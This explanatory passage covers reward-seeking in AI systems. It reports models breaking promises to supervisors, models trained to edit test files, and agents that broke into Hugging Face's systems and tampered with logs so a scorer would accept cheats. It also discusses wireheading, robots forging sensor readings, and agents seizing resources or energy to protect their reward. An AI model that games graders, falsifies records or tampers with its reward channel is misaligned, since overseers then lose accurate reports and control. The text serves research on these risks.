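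Højmark and colleagues instead changed the beliefs through further training. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated the belief as fact. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences. The researchers then trained two copies of the model under study. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse.

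Setting the two parties against each other deals with a problem that appeared in early trials. A model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style might assume that users liked it too, and adopt it to please them. With the parties opposed, the researchers could measure the difference

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f),

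where f is a feature of the code and R is the share of answers that contain it. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party on short coding tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

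They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training, each saved at a different point in reinforcement learning. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

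The effect was larger when honesty was at stake. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but can finish the job only by using it. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. When the documents said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The belief about the grader therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A task about falsifying records gave a similar pattern.

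A habit of breaking promises wouldn't respond to beliefs about the grader in this way. Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing test files also responded to such beliefs. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's coding style shifted to follow the grader. The average shift was 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned test files. Learning to edit tests seems to have also taught the models something more general about satisfying graders, though much less in Kimi's case.

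This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a wish for high scores, but most of the tests used short programming tasks. The finding that the wish grows during training comes from a single run of one model, o3, and the versions of o3 tested had not received the safety training that released models get. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The researchers had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

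### Evidence of a wish for the reward itself

Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for any behaviour that depends on beliefs about what a grader rewards. Their measure therefore doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. This matters for proposals to satisfy a model's wish for reward, because no amount of reward would satisfy a model that was trying to protect a different goal. The measure also doesn't distinguish a wish for the grader's approval from a wish for the number the grader sends to the training algorithm.

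Direct tampering is the closest thing to a test of that last distinction, and it has been rare. In the 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, even models that had learned milder kinds of gaming rewrote their reward function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Most of the time they ignored an obvious way to raise their reward, as Turner would expect. Those models were much less capable than current ones and were trained with far less reinforcement learning, so the low rate is weak evidence of what a current model would do.

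An incident in July 2026 came closer to wireheading. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found. The agents had a general method of cheating within four hours. They then spent days on coordinated attempts to make the scorer accept the cheats, some of which involved tampering with logs. Such long and adaptable work is hard to explain as habit. But a desire for high scores would explain why the agents wanted the scorer to accept their answers, without any further desire for reward. METR treats the question as open. According to The Decoder, it has asked AI companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind incidents like this and how training produced them.

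Researchers can also look for signs of reward-seeking inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns that represented the grader. Suppressing these patterns changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the patterns were helping it earn reward. But a model that aimed only to pass would need such a representation just as much as one that pursued the reward itself.

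The belief-changing method could be adapted to distinguish a model that wants high scores from one that wants the reward itself. One copy of a model would be taught that one process grades its work and another, with opposite preferences, produces the number used in training. A second copy would be taught the same with the roles swapped. A model that wants high scores should follow the preferences of whichever process it believes grades its work, and a model that wants the reward should follow those of the process it believes produces the training number. Højmark and colleagues did not make this comparison, because in their documents a single grader both judged the work and supplied the reward.

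## What is lost when drives are added into one number

Whatever the house robot ends up pursuing, it is trained on one number, which its designers compute from B, the battery reading, and T, the tidiness reading. Most designers would probably use a weighted sum, since *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way to combine several rewards. A weighted sum is easy to write down, and any standard learning algorithm can use the result.

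Critics object that a weighted sum of drives can make balanced behaviour unattainable and hide which need is unmet. It also lets a high reading on one drive compensate for the neglect of another, which might encourage wireheading.

### Balanced behaviour that no weights select

Suppose the robot can learn only three policies. Each episode ends with a score for charge and a score for tidiness, each normally between 0 and 10. If the robot stays on its charger, it scores (10, 0). If it tidies until the battery runs out, it scores (0, 10). If it divides its time, it scores only (4, 4), because it wastes time travelling to and from the charger. The designers want it to divide its time.

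If charge has a weight of w and tidiness a weight of 1 − w, staying on the charger earns 10w, tidying earns 10(1 − w), and dividing the time earns 4w + 4(1 − w), which is always 4. Dividing the time wins only if 10w and 10(1 − w) are both below 4, but no weight can be both less than 0.4 and more than 0.6. At equal weights, the other two policies earn 5 each, and at any other weights one of them earns more than 5.

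The balanced policy is still a reasonable choice, because neither of the other two matches or beats it on both scores. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term Pareto front for the set of policies that no other policy matches or beats on every objective, and all three policies belong to it. On a graph of charge against tidiness, the straight line between the other two policies passes through (5, 5), above the balanced policy at (4, 4). If the robot travelled faster and the balanced policy scored (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

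Designers seldom know in advance which side of the line a good compromise will fall on. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley write that suitable weights can be hard to find even when they exist, because a small change in the weights can change an agent's behaviour a great deal or not at all. They work on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives an agent a separate reward for each objective. In their research on avoiding side effects, they sometimes found it much harder to tune a single-reward agent to behave safely than a multi-objective one.

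A coin toss recovers some of what the weighted sum loses. If the robot tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between the two extreme policies, it averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both scores. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that random mixtures like this fill the gaps between the policies that weighted sums select. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) likewise concludes that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can use chance. The loss therefore matters only when each episode has to be balanced, as when a family needs its robot to keep its battery charged and clean up every day.

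Even when only the average matters, the weighted sum never scores the coin toss above both extremes. At equal weights, all three earn 5. If w rises to 0.51, staying on the charger earns 5.1 and the coin toss still earns 5, so the robot always charges. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) describes the same limitation, that weighted sums recover only the corners of the attainable set. Designers who want the mixture may have to train both extreme policies and add the coin toss themselves.

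### Needs that the total conceals

If charge and tidiness each have a weight of 0.5, scores of (2, 8) and (8, 2) both give a total of 5, although the battery is nearly flat in the first case and the rooms are a mess in the second. Other weights would separate these two cases but give the same total to different ones. With 0.6 on charge and 0.4 on tidiness, for example, (2, 8) and (4, 5) both give 4.4.

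How much this matters depends on what else the robot can observe. If it also sees B and T, it can learn to charge when B is low and tidy when T is low, but if it receives only the total, it can't tell which one is low. The total can also hide an action's effects. If tidying a room raises T by one point and lowers B by one point, the total stays the same, and the robot can't tell from the reward alone that anything happened.

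The total is also a poor record if the designers later change the weights. Suppose they choose 0.7 for charge and 0.3 for tidiness. Then (2, 8) should earn 3.8 and (8, 2) should earn 6.2. If the designers stored only the old total of 5 for each episode, they can't work out which new reward applies.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, regard slow adaptation to changed priorities as a major weakness of scalar rewards, which consist of a single number. An agent that receives a separate reward for each objective can follow one policy while learning which policies would be best under other priorities. If the priorities change, it can switch almost immediately. An agent trained on a single total may be able to keep what it has learned about how the world works, but it needs new experience to learn which actions earn the new reward. Separate rewards also make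 decisions easier to explain. For example, a robot could report that it took a slightly slower route because this halved the chance of hitting someone.

Designers can avoid much of this loss by storing the separate readings before combining them. Replacing the sum with another formula won't solve the problem, because almost any useful formula gives the same reward to some different pairs of readings. For example, if the reward is the lower of the two readings, (2, 8) and (8, 2) both earn 2.

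### How one drive pays for another

A weighted sum trades drives off against each other at a fixed rate. At equal weights, one more point of charge makes up for the loss of one point of tidiness, even when the battery is nearly full and the house is filthy.

Suppose the robot finds a way to force its charge score up to 100, although scores without forgery stop at 10. This takes the whole episode, so the robot scores 100 for charge and 0 for tidiness. At equal weights its total is 50, while the best policy without forgery gives 5. Giving tidiness more weight doesn't help much, because forgery's total of 100w beats the 10(1 − w) from tidying whenever w, the weight on charge, is above 1/11, or about 0.09. A weight below that would prevent the forgery, but only by making charge count for so little that the robot would do best to tidy until its battery ran out.

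A robot with a single drive would have the same reason to forge its reading, but a weighted sum lets the gain from one forged reading outweigh losses on every other drive. If the robot instead earned the lower of its two scores, the policy that scores (100, 0) would earn 0, and the balanced policy would score higher, with 4.

The forged result (100, 0) wins by such a large margin because the robot uses a weighted sum and has no limit on its scores. If the software rejected any score above 10, forging the charge score would give (10, 0), no better than sitting on the charger. Without a limit, one forged score can make up for any amount of neglect elsewhere, whereas raising a score from 8 to a limit of 10 can make up for at most 2 points at equal weights.

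Weighted sums explain the neglect of other drives best when tampering also takes continual effort and so leaves less time for them, as pressing the lever did for the hungry rats. The house robot, however, can tape a photograph over its camera in a minute and spend the rest of the episode on its charger, for a recorded score of about (10, 10). The rooms stay messy, but the robot looks after its battery better than it did when it was tidying.

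### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. If so, a designer can always express a goal as one reward, although the right reward may not be a weighted sum of drives.

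In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, make a further claim, which they distinguish from the reward hypothesis. They suggest that an agent maximising reward in a rich enough environment would develop the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that tries to minimise its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. The game-playing program AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences in Go, although its only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Even a reward for collecting round pebbles might lead a sufficiently capable agent to study the tides or set up a pebble-collecting company.

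Silver and colleagues note that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They treat multi-objective learning as a specialised problem and expect a solution to the general problem of maximising one reward to cover it. Sutton made the point more bluntly in 2015, when he told Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley after their talk on multi-objective learning that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

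Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations can't reach every good compromise, as the three-policy example shows. They also argue that methods for lists of rewards are more general than methods for single rewards. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists can also handle a single reward, but not the reverse.

They also draw on biology. Evolution may favour whatever helps an animal reproduce, but the animal itself pursues food, water, company and much else. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may compare these on something like a common scale, but the weight each one gets changes with the animal's condition, so food counts for more when the animal is hungry. This is good evidence against fixed weights but weaker evidence against a single number, because the animal could still calculate one value for each option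 when it chooses.

Vamplew and colleagues also object to the pebble example on safety grounds, because it reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. They argue that separate rewards for safety and ethics would make such an outcome less likely. But the main danger in both stories comes from pursuing a narrow goal without limit. Adding a safety score to a pebble score would help only if the agent could not make up for poor safety with more pebbles.

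The two sides are mostly arguing about different things. AlphaZero shows that one reward can produce a wide range of skills when there is one clear aim. The game has no competing aims, so AlphaZero can't show whether one reward is a good way to express a compromise between them. Vamplew and colleagues accept that maximising a single reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation. They also accept that an agent with a single reward might develop its own internal rewards for different needs, as animals did under evolution, but they think it is more practical to build those rewards in.

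### Single rewards that are not weighted sums

The best reply to the critics is that a single reward can be any function of the drives. For example, the designers could reward the robot at each step with the lower of B and T. This reward depends only on the current readings, so an ordinary learning algorithm can use it. A robot with a full battery then gains nothing from charging and has to tidy to increase its reward.

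The three-policy example is harder, because the scores build up over the episode and what the robot should do next depends on what it has already done. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a general solution. The designer gives every possible history of events a value, and the reward for each step is the change in value it brings.

Suppose the value of a history is the lower of the two running totals, and each reward is the increase in that value. The robot first gains 3 points of charge, which brings the totals to (3, 0). The lower total is still 0, so the robot gets no reward. It then gains 2 points of tidiness, for totals of (3, 2) and a reward of 2. Two more points of tidiness bring the totals to (3, 4), and the lower total rises from 2 to 3, so the reward is 1. If later rewards count in full, the rewards add up to 3, the lower of the final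 totals. Under this scheme each extreme policy earns 0 and the balanced policy earns 4. A single reward can therefore select the balanced policy, which the weighted sum put out of reach.

Bowling and colleagues show that this solution works whenever the designer's preferences satisfy four standard axioms, which come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
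- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a gamble that offers A is better than the same gamble with B in its place.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The drawback is that the reward may depend on the agent's entire history, which a real system may not be able to store. In the example, two running totals are enough. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that the agent also needs to see these totals, because its best next action depends on them, and ask why it shouldn't then learn from them directly. They also warn that the agent will learn slowly if it gets its reward only at the end of an episode. Rewarding each change in value, with a negative reward when the value falls, avoids some of that delay.

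#### What a reward without memory can express

Many learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. Bowling and colleagues show that this assumption requires a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step before two different histories multiplies the difference in their values by a fixed factor.

The lower-total rule breaks this axiom. Suppose one history brings 2 points of charge and another brings 2 points of tidiness. Both have a value of 0. If a step that brings 2 points of tidiness comes before each of them, the totals for charge and tidiness become (2, 2) and (0, 4), with values of 2 and 0. No multiplying factor can turn the original difference of 0 into a difference of 2. The designer can restore the missing information by including the running totals in the description of the situation.

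Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that depend on the agent's expected return from each drive. They prove that a Markov reward can rank all policies correctly only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those returns. Apart from trivial cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot rank policies by their lowest return or by how many returns reach a threshold. It also cannot express strict priorities among drives or goals such as "maximise tidiness, provided that the return for charge is at least 5".

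The theorem is about returns, so it doesn't prevent designers from using the lower of the two current readings as a reward. It also requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate require this because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. If the designers only need one particular policy to come out best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, they can reward those actions, but they would have to know the right policy before training began.

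A second theorem limits one way of building a drive that satiates, which is to make the value of a return level off. It applies when γ is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. If two Markov rewards rank every possible sequence of events in the same order, one return must be the other multiplied by a constant, plus a constant. So a designer can't reshape the reward at each step to turn a steadily growing return into, say, its logarithm.

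The theorem covers only rewards without memory, so it does not contradict the claim by Silver and colleagues that a single reward can represent risk-averse preferences, which economists usually model with a value that levels off. Silver and colleagues let the environment, which produces the reward, depend on the agent's whole history. The theorem also has exceptions in particular environments. For example, if the agent never returns to an earlier situation and earns reward only at the end, the designers can apply any formula they like to that final reward.

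#### Goals that no single reward can express

Even a reward that depends on the robot's full history cannot express some goals. Suppose a family has several identical robots, cares only about their two average scores, and wants the lower one to be as high as possible. The coin toss is then the best policy. The table compares this goal with the two kinds of single reward.

| Policy | Average scores | Equal-weight sum | Lower score in each episode, averaged | Lower of the two average scores |
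|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always tidy | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Divide the time | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No single reward can produce the ranking in the last column. The expected reward from a fair coin toss is halfway between the expected rewards of its two outcomes, so the toss can't be better than both. This goal breaks the independence axiom, and Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can break it too, for example when an agent has to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above zero. Such limits are common in engineering, so these exceptions matter in practice. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley make the same distinction between balance in each episode and balance on average, and point out that only an agent with separate rewards can aim for balance on average.

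Strict priorities violate the continuity axiom. Suppose the designers think any gain in safety, however small, is worth more than any amount of tidiness. They could give safety a weight of 1,000 and tidiness a weight of 1. But a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a point of safety would then be worth only 0.001, and the robot would give it up for one point of tidiness. A larger weight on safety would make such trades rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

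Other goals violate the completeness axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the reward hypothesis leaves no room for values that we can't compare. Someone may be unable to say whether justice matters more than mercy in a particular case, yet not be indifferent between them. A single reward would still rank one above the other or score them equally. Some people would call such preferences irrational and accept the loss. Designers who disagree would need to keep the rewards separate or leave the choice to a person.

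### Separate signals for separate parts of an agent

Steven Byrnes gives a different reason for using several rewards. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, his reply to Silver and colleagues, he argues that different parts of an agent may need different training signals.

Byrnes's first example is a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better. But the bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. If a better song always brought more reward, a poor singer would find practice unrewarding and might give up. Rewarding improvement wouldn't solve this, because a bird that improves slowly would still get little reward for practising. His solution, which he says also evolved, is to give opposite signals to the part of the brain that controls the song and the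 part that decides whether to practise.

One reader objected in the comments on *Reward Is Not Enough* that a capable learner with enough time would discover that practice leads to reward later, so evolution had only taken a shortcut. Byrnes replied that some single reward could probably produce any motivation in principle, but that we might have no way to calculate it. The reader later agreed that one imperfect reward might not be enough. Byrnes's argument is therefore about what designers can build, and it doesn't contradict the mathematical results on what a single reward can express.

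His second example is closer to wireheading. He imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain learns from one signal. When a huge spider runs at Ned, the signal changes every part of his brain to make such experiences less likely. Ned becomes less keen on camping, which is useful, but he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling and less likely to recognise a spider.

The house robot could develop the same fault. If its reward also trains the image-recognition program that produces T, training can raise the reward by making the program classify messy rooms as tidy. The robot wouldn't need a photograph, and it might never take an action that looked like tampering. Its designers can prevent this by training the program on pictures that people have labelled and never letting the reward adjust it. Byrnes notes that the brain seems to protect itself in a similar way, since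 the parts that calculate its reward either don't learn at all or learn from other signals.

Byrnes also applies the idea to an AI that invents solar panels and reports on its work. If the same reward trains both its planning and its choice of words, an AI that cares too much about solar panels might mislead people to get its design approved. He suggests that the part that chooses the words be rewarded only for clear and honest communication.

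Under this approach, parts with different aims may try to trick or hack one another, a risk Byrnes acknowledges. A commenter added that evolution could test designs on millions of birds, which human designers can't do, and that a balance between competing parts may fail when the environment changes. Byrnes thinks designers will have to deal with competing parts in any case. Training, for example, changes an agent but isn't directed at the agent's current goals.

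Byrnes also doubts that any reward function can teach an agent to avoid wireheading, because wireheading brings a high reward by definition. He concludes that at least part of the protection has to come from how designers build the agent. His argument applies equally to an agent with several rewards.

### Why separate rewards don't prevent tampering

An agent that receives B and T separately still needs a rule for choosing between pairs of readings. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that their agents combine the rewards internally. If the rule is a weighted sum, (100, 0) beats the honest options as it did before. Keeping the rewards separate preserves information, but the agent needs a different rule to stop a high reading on one drive from making up for a low reading on the other.

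A better rule makes tampering harder but doesn't remove the incentive. If the robot ranks outcomes by the lower of its two readings, it gains nothing by forging T while the battery is flat. But it can still gain by forging both readings, or by forging T and actually keeping its battery charged. Africa and Ting's proof still holds, under the same three assumptions, if the agent values each step by applying a fixed rule to its readings.

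Separate rewards can give the agent more ways to tamper. The house robot could interfere with the battery gauge, the camera, either stored reading, or the rule that combines them. A second reward makes tampering harder only if the robot needs separate access to forge it. If both readings are in the same unprotected memory, the robot can change them together.

Separate readings make crude tampering easier to detect. On the robot's original scale of 0 to 100, a log entry of (100, 0) is suspicious, but the average of the two readings is 50, which could also have come from an honest (50, 50). However, a robot that had learned to avoid suspicion could record a tidiness of 82 instead of 100, and the designers would have to look at the rooms to detect the tampering.

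## Screening out drives that never run out

Separate readings and a good rule for combining them won't help if one of the drives is a bad one to begin with. Suppose the house robot's designers consider adding a drive for reward itself, a drive to rank above the other robots in the street, or a drive to acquire money, electricity and spare parts. They can ask three questions about any drive before they build it in:

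- Does it have a stopping point? At some level the agent should have enough, so that more adds nothing.
- Is the cheapest way to fill it the intended one? An agent that is good at maximising reward will tend to find the cheapest way, whether or not the designers thought of it.
- Does one agent's gain require another's loss? If so, agents that share the drive can't all be satisfied, and each has a reason to hold the others back.

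The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a value satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it, as with wanting a warm bed. Wanting as many paperclips as possible is insatiable, because more resources would always allow more paperclips. An agent with satiable values could get nearly everything it wants from a small share of the world's resources, so it has less reason to fight over them.

The robot's existing drives do fairly well on these questions. The drive to charge stops when the battery is full, plugging in is the easiest way to fill it, and the neighbours lose nothing unless two robots share a charger. The drive to tidy also has a stopping point and doesn't set the robot against others, but taping a photograph over the camera is easier than tidying. The designers can prevent that by protecting the camera, so one bad answer isn't always a reason to drop a drive. A drive for reward,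 status or resources is harder to repair because the goal itself is the problem.

### A drive for reward itself

If an agent wants reward for its own sake and can reach its reward channel, tampering with that channel is usually the easiest way to satisfy the drive. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives a simple example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A chess robot keeps an internal count of the games it has won. If its goal is to maximize this count, it can increase it without playing chess.

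Whether a drive for reward has a stopping point is less obvious, since designers can cap the reward at each step. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would keep working to secure its reward even with such a cap. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument by imagining a box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera sees.

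Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera, so the agent can't tell which one determines its reward. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so from then on the agent works to keep a 1 in front of the camera and ignores the box.

An agent that already sees a 1 can't raise its reward at that step, but it could still lose the reward later. An asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person might damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make such damage a little less likely. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

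A short calculation shows why the cap doesn't help. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step until something breaks the camera, and nothing after that. If h is the chance of a break between one step and the next, the expected return is

1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

With γ = 0.99, this comes to about 50.3 when h is 1 in 100, 91.0 when it is 1 in 1,000 and 99.0 when it is 1 in 10,000. With no risk, it would be 100. Each tenfold cut in the risk adds less than the one before but always adds something, so the agent stops reducing the risk only when doing so would lose it more reward than it gains. The designers could subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward, but an agent that controls what its camera sees can avoid the penalty too.

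The paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rests on six assumptions, which in plain terms are:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis that the designers would like it to believe, such as that the box is what counts.
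- An experiment to separate the hypotheses costs it little.
- If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

Critics have mostly disputed that the agent would try to get reward at all. Turner's argument that training need not produce a reward optimiser supports this objection. One critic compared the agent to a monk who refuses a drug he knows would feel better than any meditation, because taking it would change what he cares about.

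Cohen replied that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. For example, an agent that gets 50 tries at each of many unfamiliar video games has to work out what earns points in each one and then do it. It would probably then try the same strategy elsewhere. This is a good reply for agents that keep learning on new tasks, but it's weaker for a robot that does the same chores every day and never needs to work out what its reward depends on. Cohen similarly accepts that an agent that has only seen chessboards may have a large bias against the idea that its reward comes from a memory cell in a computer.

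The critic who gave the example of the monk also objected that the assumptions show only that the agent may interfere with its reward, and that it takes further argument to show this would lead to disaster. Much depends on how far ahead the agent plans. With γ = 0.5, the return can't exceed 2, and cutting the risk of a break from 1 in 1,000 to zero adds only about 0.002, so even a small loss of reward would outweigh the gain.

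*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes the same incentive for a reward-learning agent to gain power over its own reward. It proposes sealing the agent in a room with a human operator for each episode and having it care only about that episode's reward. The drive then ends with the episode, even though no amount of reward satisfies it. The designers still have to keep the room sealed, and the agent can no longer plan over months.

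Two agents that each want reward need not compete, since each has its own reward channel, but they become rivals when both want the same energy to protect those channels.

### Status

Status depends on comparison, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, from relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying the need lifts them above others. He expected living standards in the richer countries to be four to eight times as high within a century, and thought that people might then have their absolute needs met and turn to other things. He allowed that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

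Economists call a good positional when its value depends on how it compares with what other people have. A drive for status turns ordinary work into a positional good. Suppose two neighbouring robots each get a reward equal to their own tidiness score minus the other's, minus a penalty for effort. An extra hour of cleaning raises a robot's score by 5 and its effort penalty by 2. If neither works the extra hour, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 3 and its neighbour gets −5. Each robot therefore does better by working the hour whatever the other does, but if both work it, each gets −2.

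The owners might still be pleased, because both houses are tidier. But a robot can get the same lead by tipping rubbish into its neighbour's hall until the neighbour's score falls by 5. If that takes ten minutes and cleaning takes an hour, the robot has reason to tip rubbish instead, and both owners end up worse off than if their robots had no drive for status.

Whether a status drive has a stopping point depends on how the designers measure status. If they use the robot's lead over its neighbours, the drive never stops, because the lead could always be larger. If they use its rank, the drive stops at first place, but only one robot in the street can hold first place, and it has to keep defending it. The designers would do better to set an absolute standard that every robot in the street could meet at once, such as a rating of at least four out of five from the robot's own household.

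But an absolute need doesn't always have a stopping point. A later discussion of Keynes with the same title, *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019), gives the example of health care, on which people spend more and more over time. The need for medical care is hardly relative. Yet unlike "free of infection," "as healthy as possible" is a standard that keeps rising as new treatments give people more to want. Designers therefore have to ask separately whether a drive has a stopping point and whether it involves rivalry.

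Relative needs can also affect what a whole economy produces. The theoretical model in *Economic Possibilities for the Grandchildern of John Maynard Keynes* has two possible sources of lasting growth. One is research that costs little at low levels, which spreads growth efficiently across products. The other is insatiable needs, mainly relative ones, which typically lead to the "wrong kind" of growth. The model is about economies, but a street of competing robots could similarly put most of its effort into whatever determines rank.

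Steven Byrnes thinks the human desire to impress others comes at least partly from instincts that evolved because people live in groups. On his view, an AI would have such instincts only if its designers put them in, so they could leave out the drive for status. Another writer objected, in an online exchange with Byrnes, that a general drive to gain influence over the future is enough to explain why people want status. If that's right, an agent with no status drive could still seek status whenever it was useful.

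### Resources without limit

A drive to acquire as much as possible has no stopping point, and the easiest way to pursue it may be harmful. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways an agent might get others' resources. Which is easiest depends on how strong the agent is and how well the owners protect their property.

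An agent that always wants more resources can sometimes get them without taking them from others. Omohundro notes that the same motive would lead agents to develop better ways of using resources, such as solar and fusion energy, and a robot that puts a solar panel on an empty roof takes nothing from anyone. But roofs, land and matter are limited, so an agent that never has enough will eventually want some that other people are using.

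A stopping point can greatly change which gambles an agent takes. Suppose an agent holds 10 units of some resource and can try to seize a million, but loses everything if it fails. If its utility (the score it gives to an outcome) rises in proportion to its holdings, it compares 10 with 1,000,000 × p, where p is its chance of success. It makes the attempt whenever p is above 1 in 100,000, so it would try even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

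Now suppose the agent's utility levels off. A simple formula for this is

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/5),

where x is the number of units it holds and exp is the exponential function. Utility is 0 when it holds nothing and approaches 1 as its holdings grow. Ten units already give 1 − exp(−2), or about 0.86, while a million give almost exactly 1. The attempt is worth p × 1, so the agent needs a chance of success of about 86%.

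The table shows how the answer changes with what each agent already holds.

| Units held | Linear agent tries if the chance is above | Agent whose utility levels off tries if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 18% |
| 5 | 5 in 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10 | 10 in 1,000,000 | 86% |
| 30 | 30 in 1,000,000 | 99.8% |

The agent in the right-hand column is cautious only when it already has most of what it wants. With one unit, it would risk everything on a one-in-five chance. So designers who want a cautious agent need to keep it well supplied and give it the right utility function.

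The formula also has no stopping point, because utility never quite reaches 1. If a failed attempt carried no penalty, this agent would try for the million at any chance above zero, just as the linear one would. With a hard cap at 10 units, an agent holding 10 would have nothing left to gain. A small utility penalty for each attempt can also stop the agent. At 30 units, it is only about 0.0025 short of the maximum, so a penalty of 0.01 is enough.

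Utility that levels off makes an agent less eager for more resources, but can make it more eager to protect what it has. Suppose the agent with 10 units faces a 1% risk of losing them all. A linear agent would give up at most 0.1 units to remove the risk. The agent whose utility levels off would give up about 0.31, because the loss would hurt it far more than a gain of the same size would help. This stronger drive for security is the same problem that Cohen and his co-authors found with capped reward.

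### Resources as a means to other goals

The main objection to screening drives is that agents may seek resources without a built-in drive for them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Its example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win if someone switches it off, and it can do more with extra time, space, matter and energy. It has no separate drive for resources that designers could remove.

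*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this argument mathematically. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Some actions use up resources, and some produce more than they use. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and picks the plan with the highest sum.

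They then ask when the agent will leave alone a region it doesn't care about. They prove that every best plan extracts resources from such a region if two conditions hold. The extraction has to yield at least as much as it uses, as a solar panel does when it generates at least the energy used to make it. And the resources have to let the agent get a better result elsewhere than it could without them.

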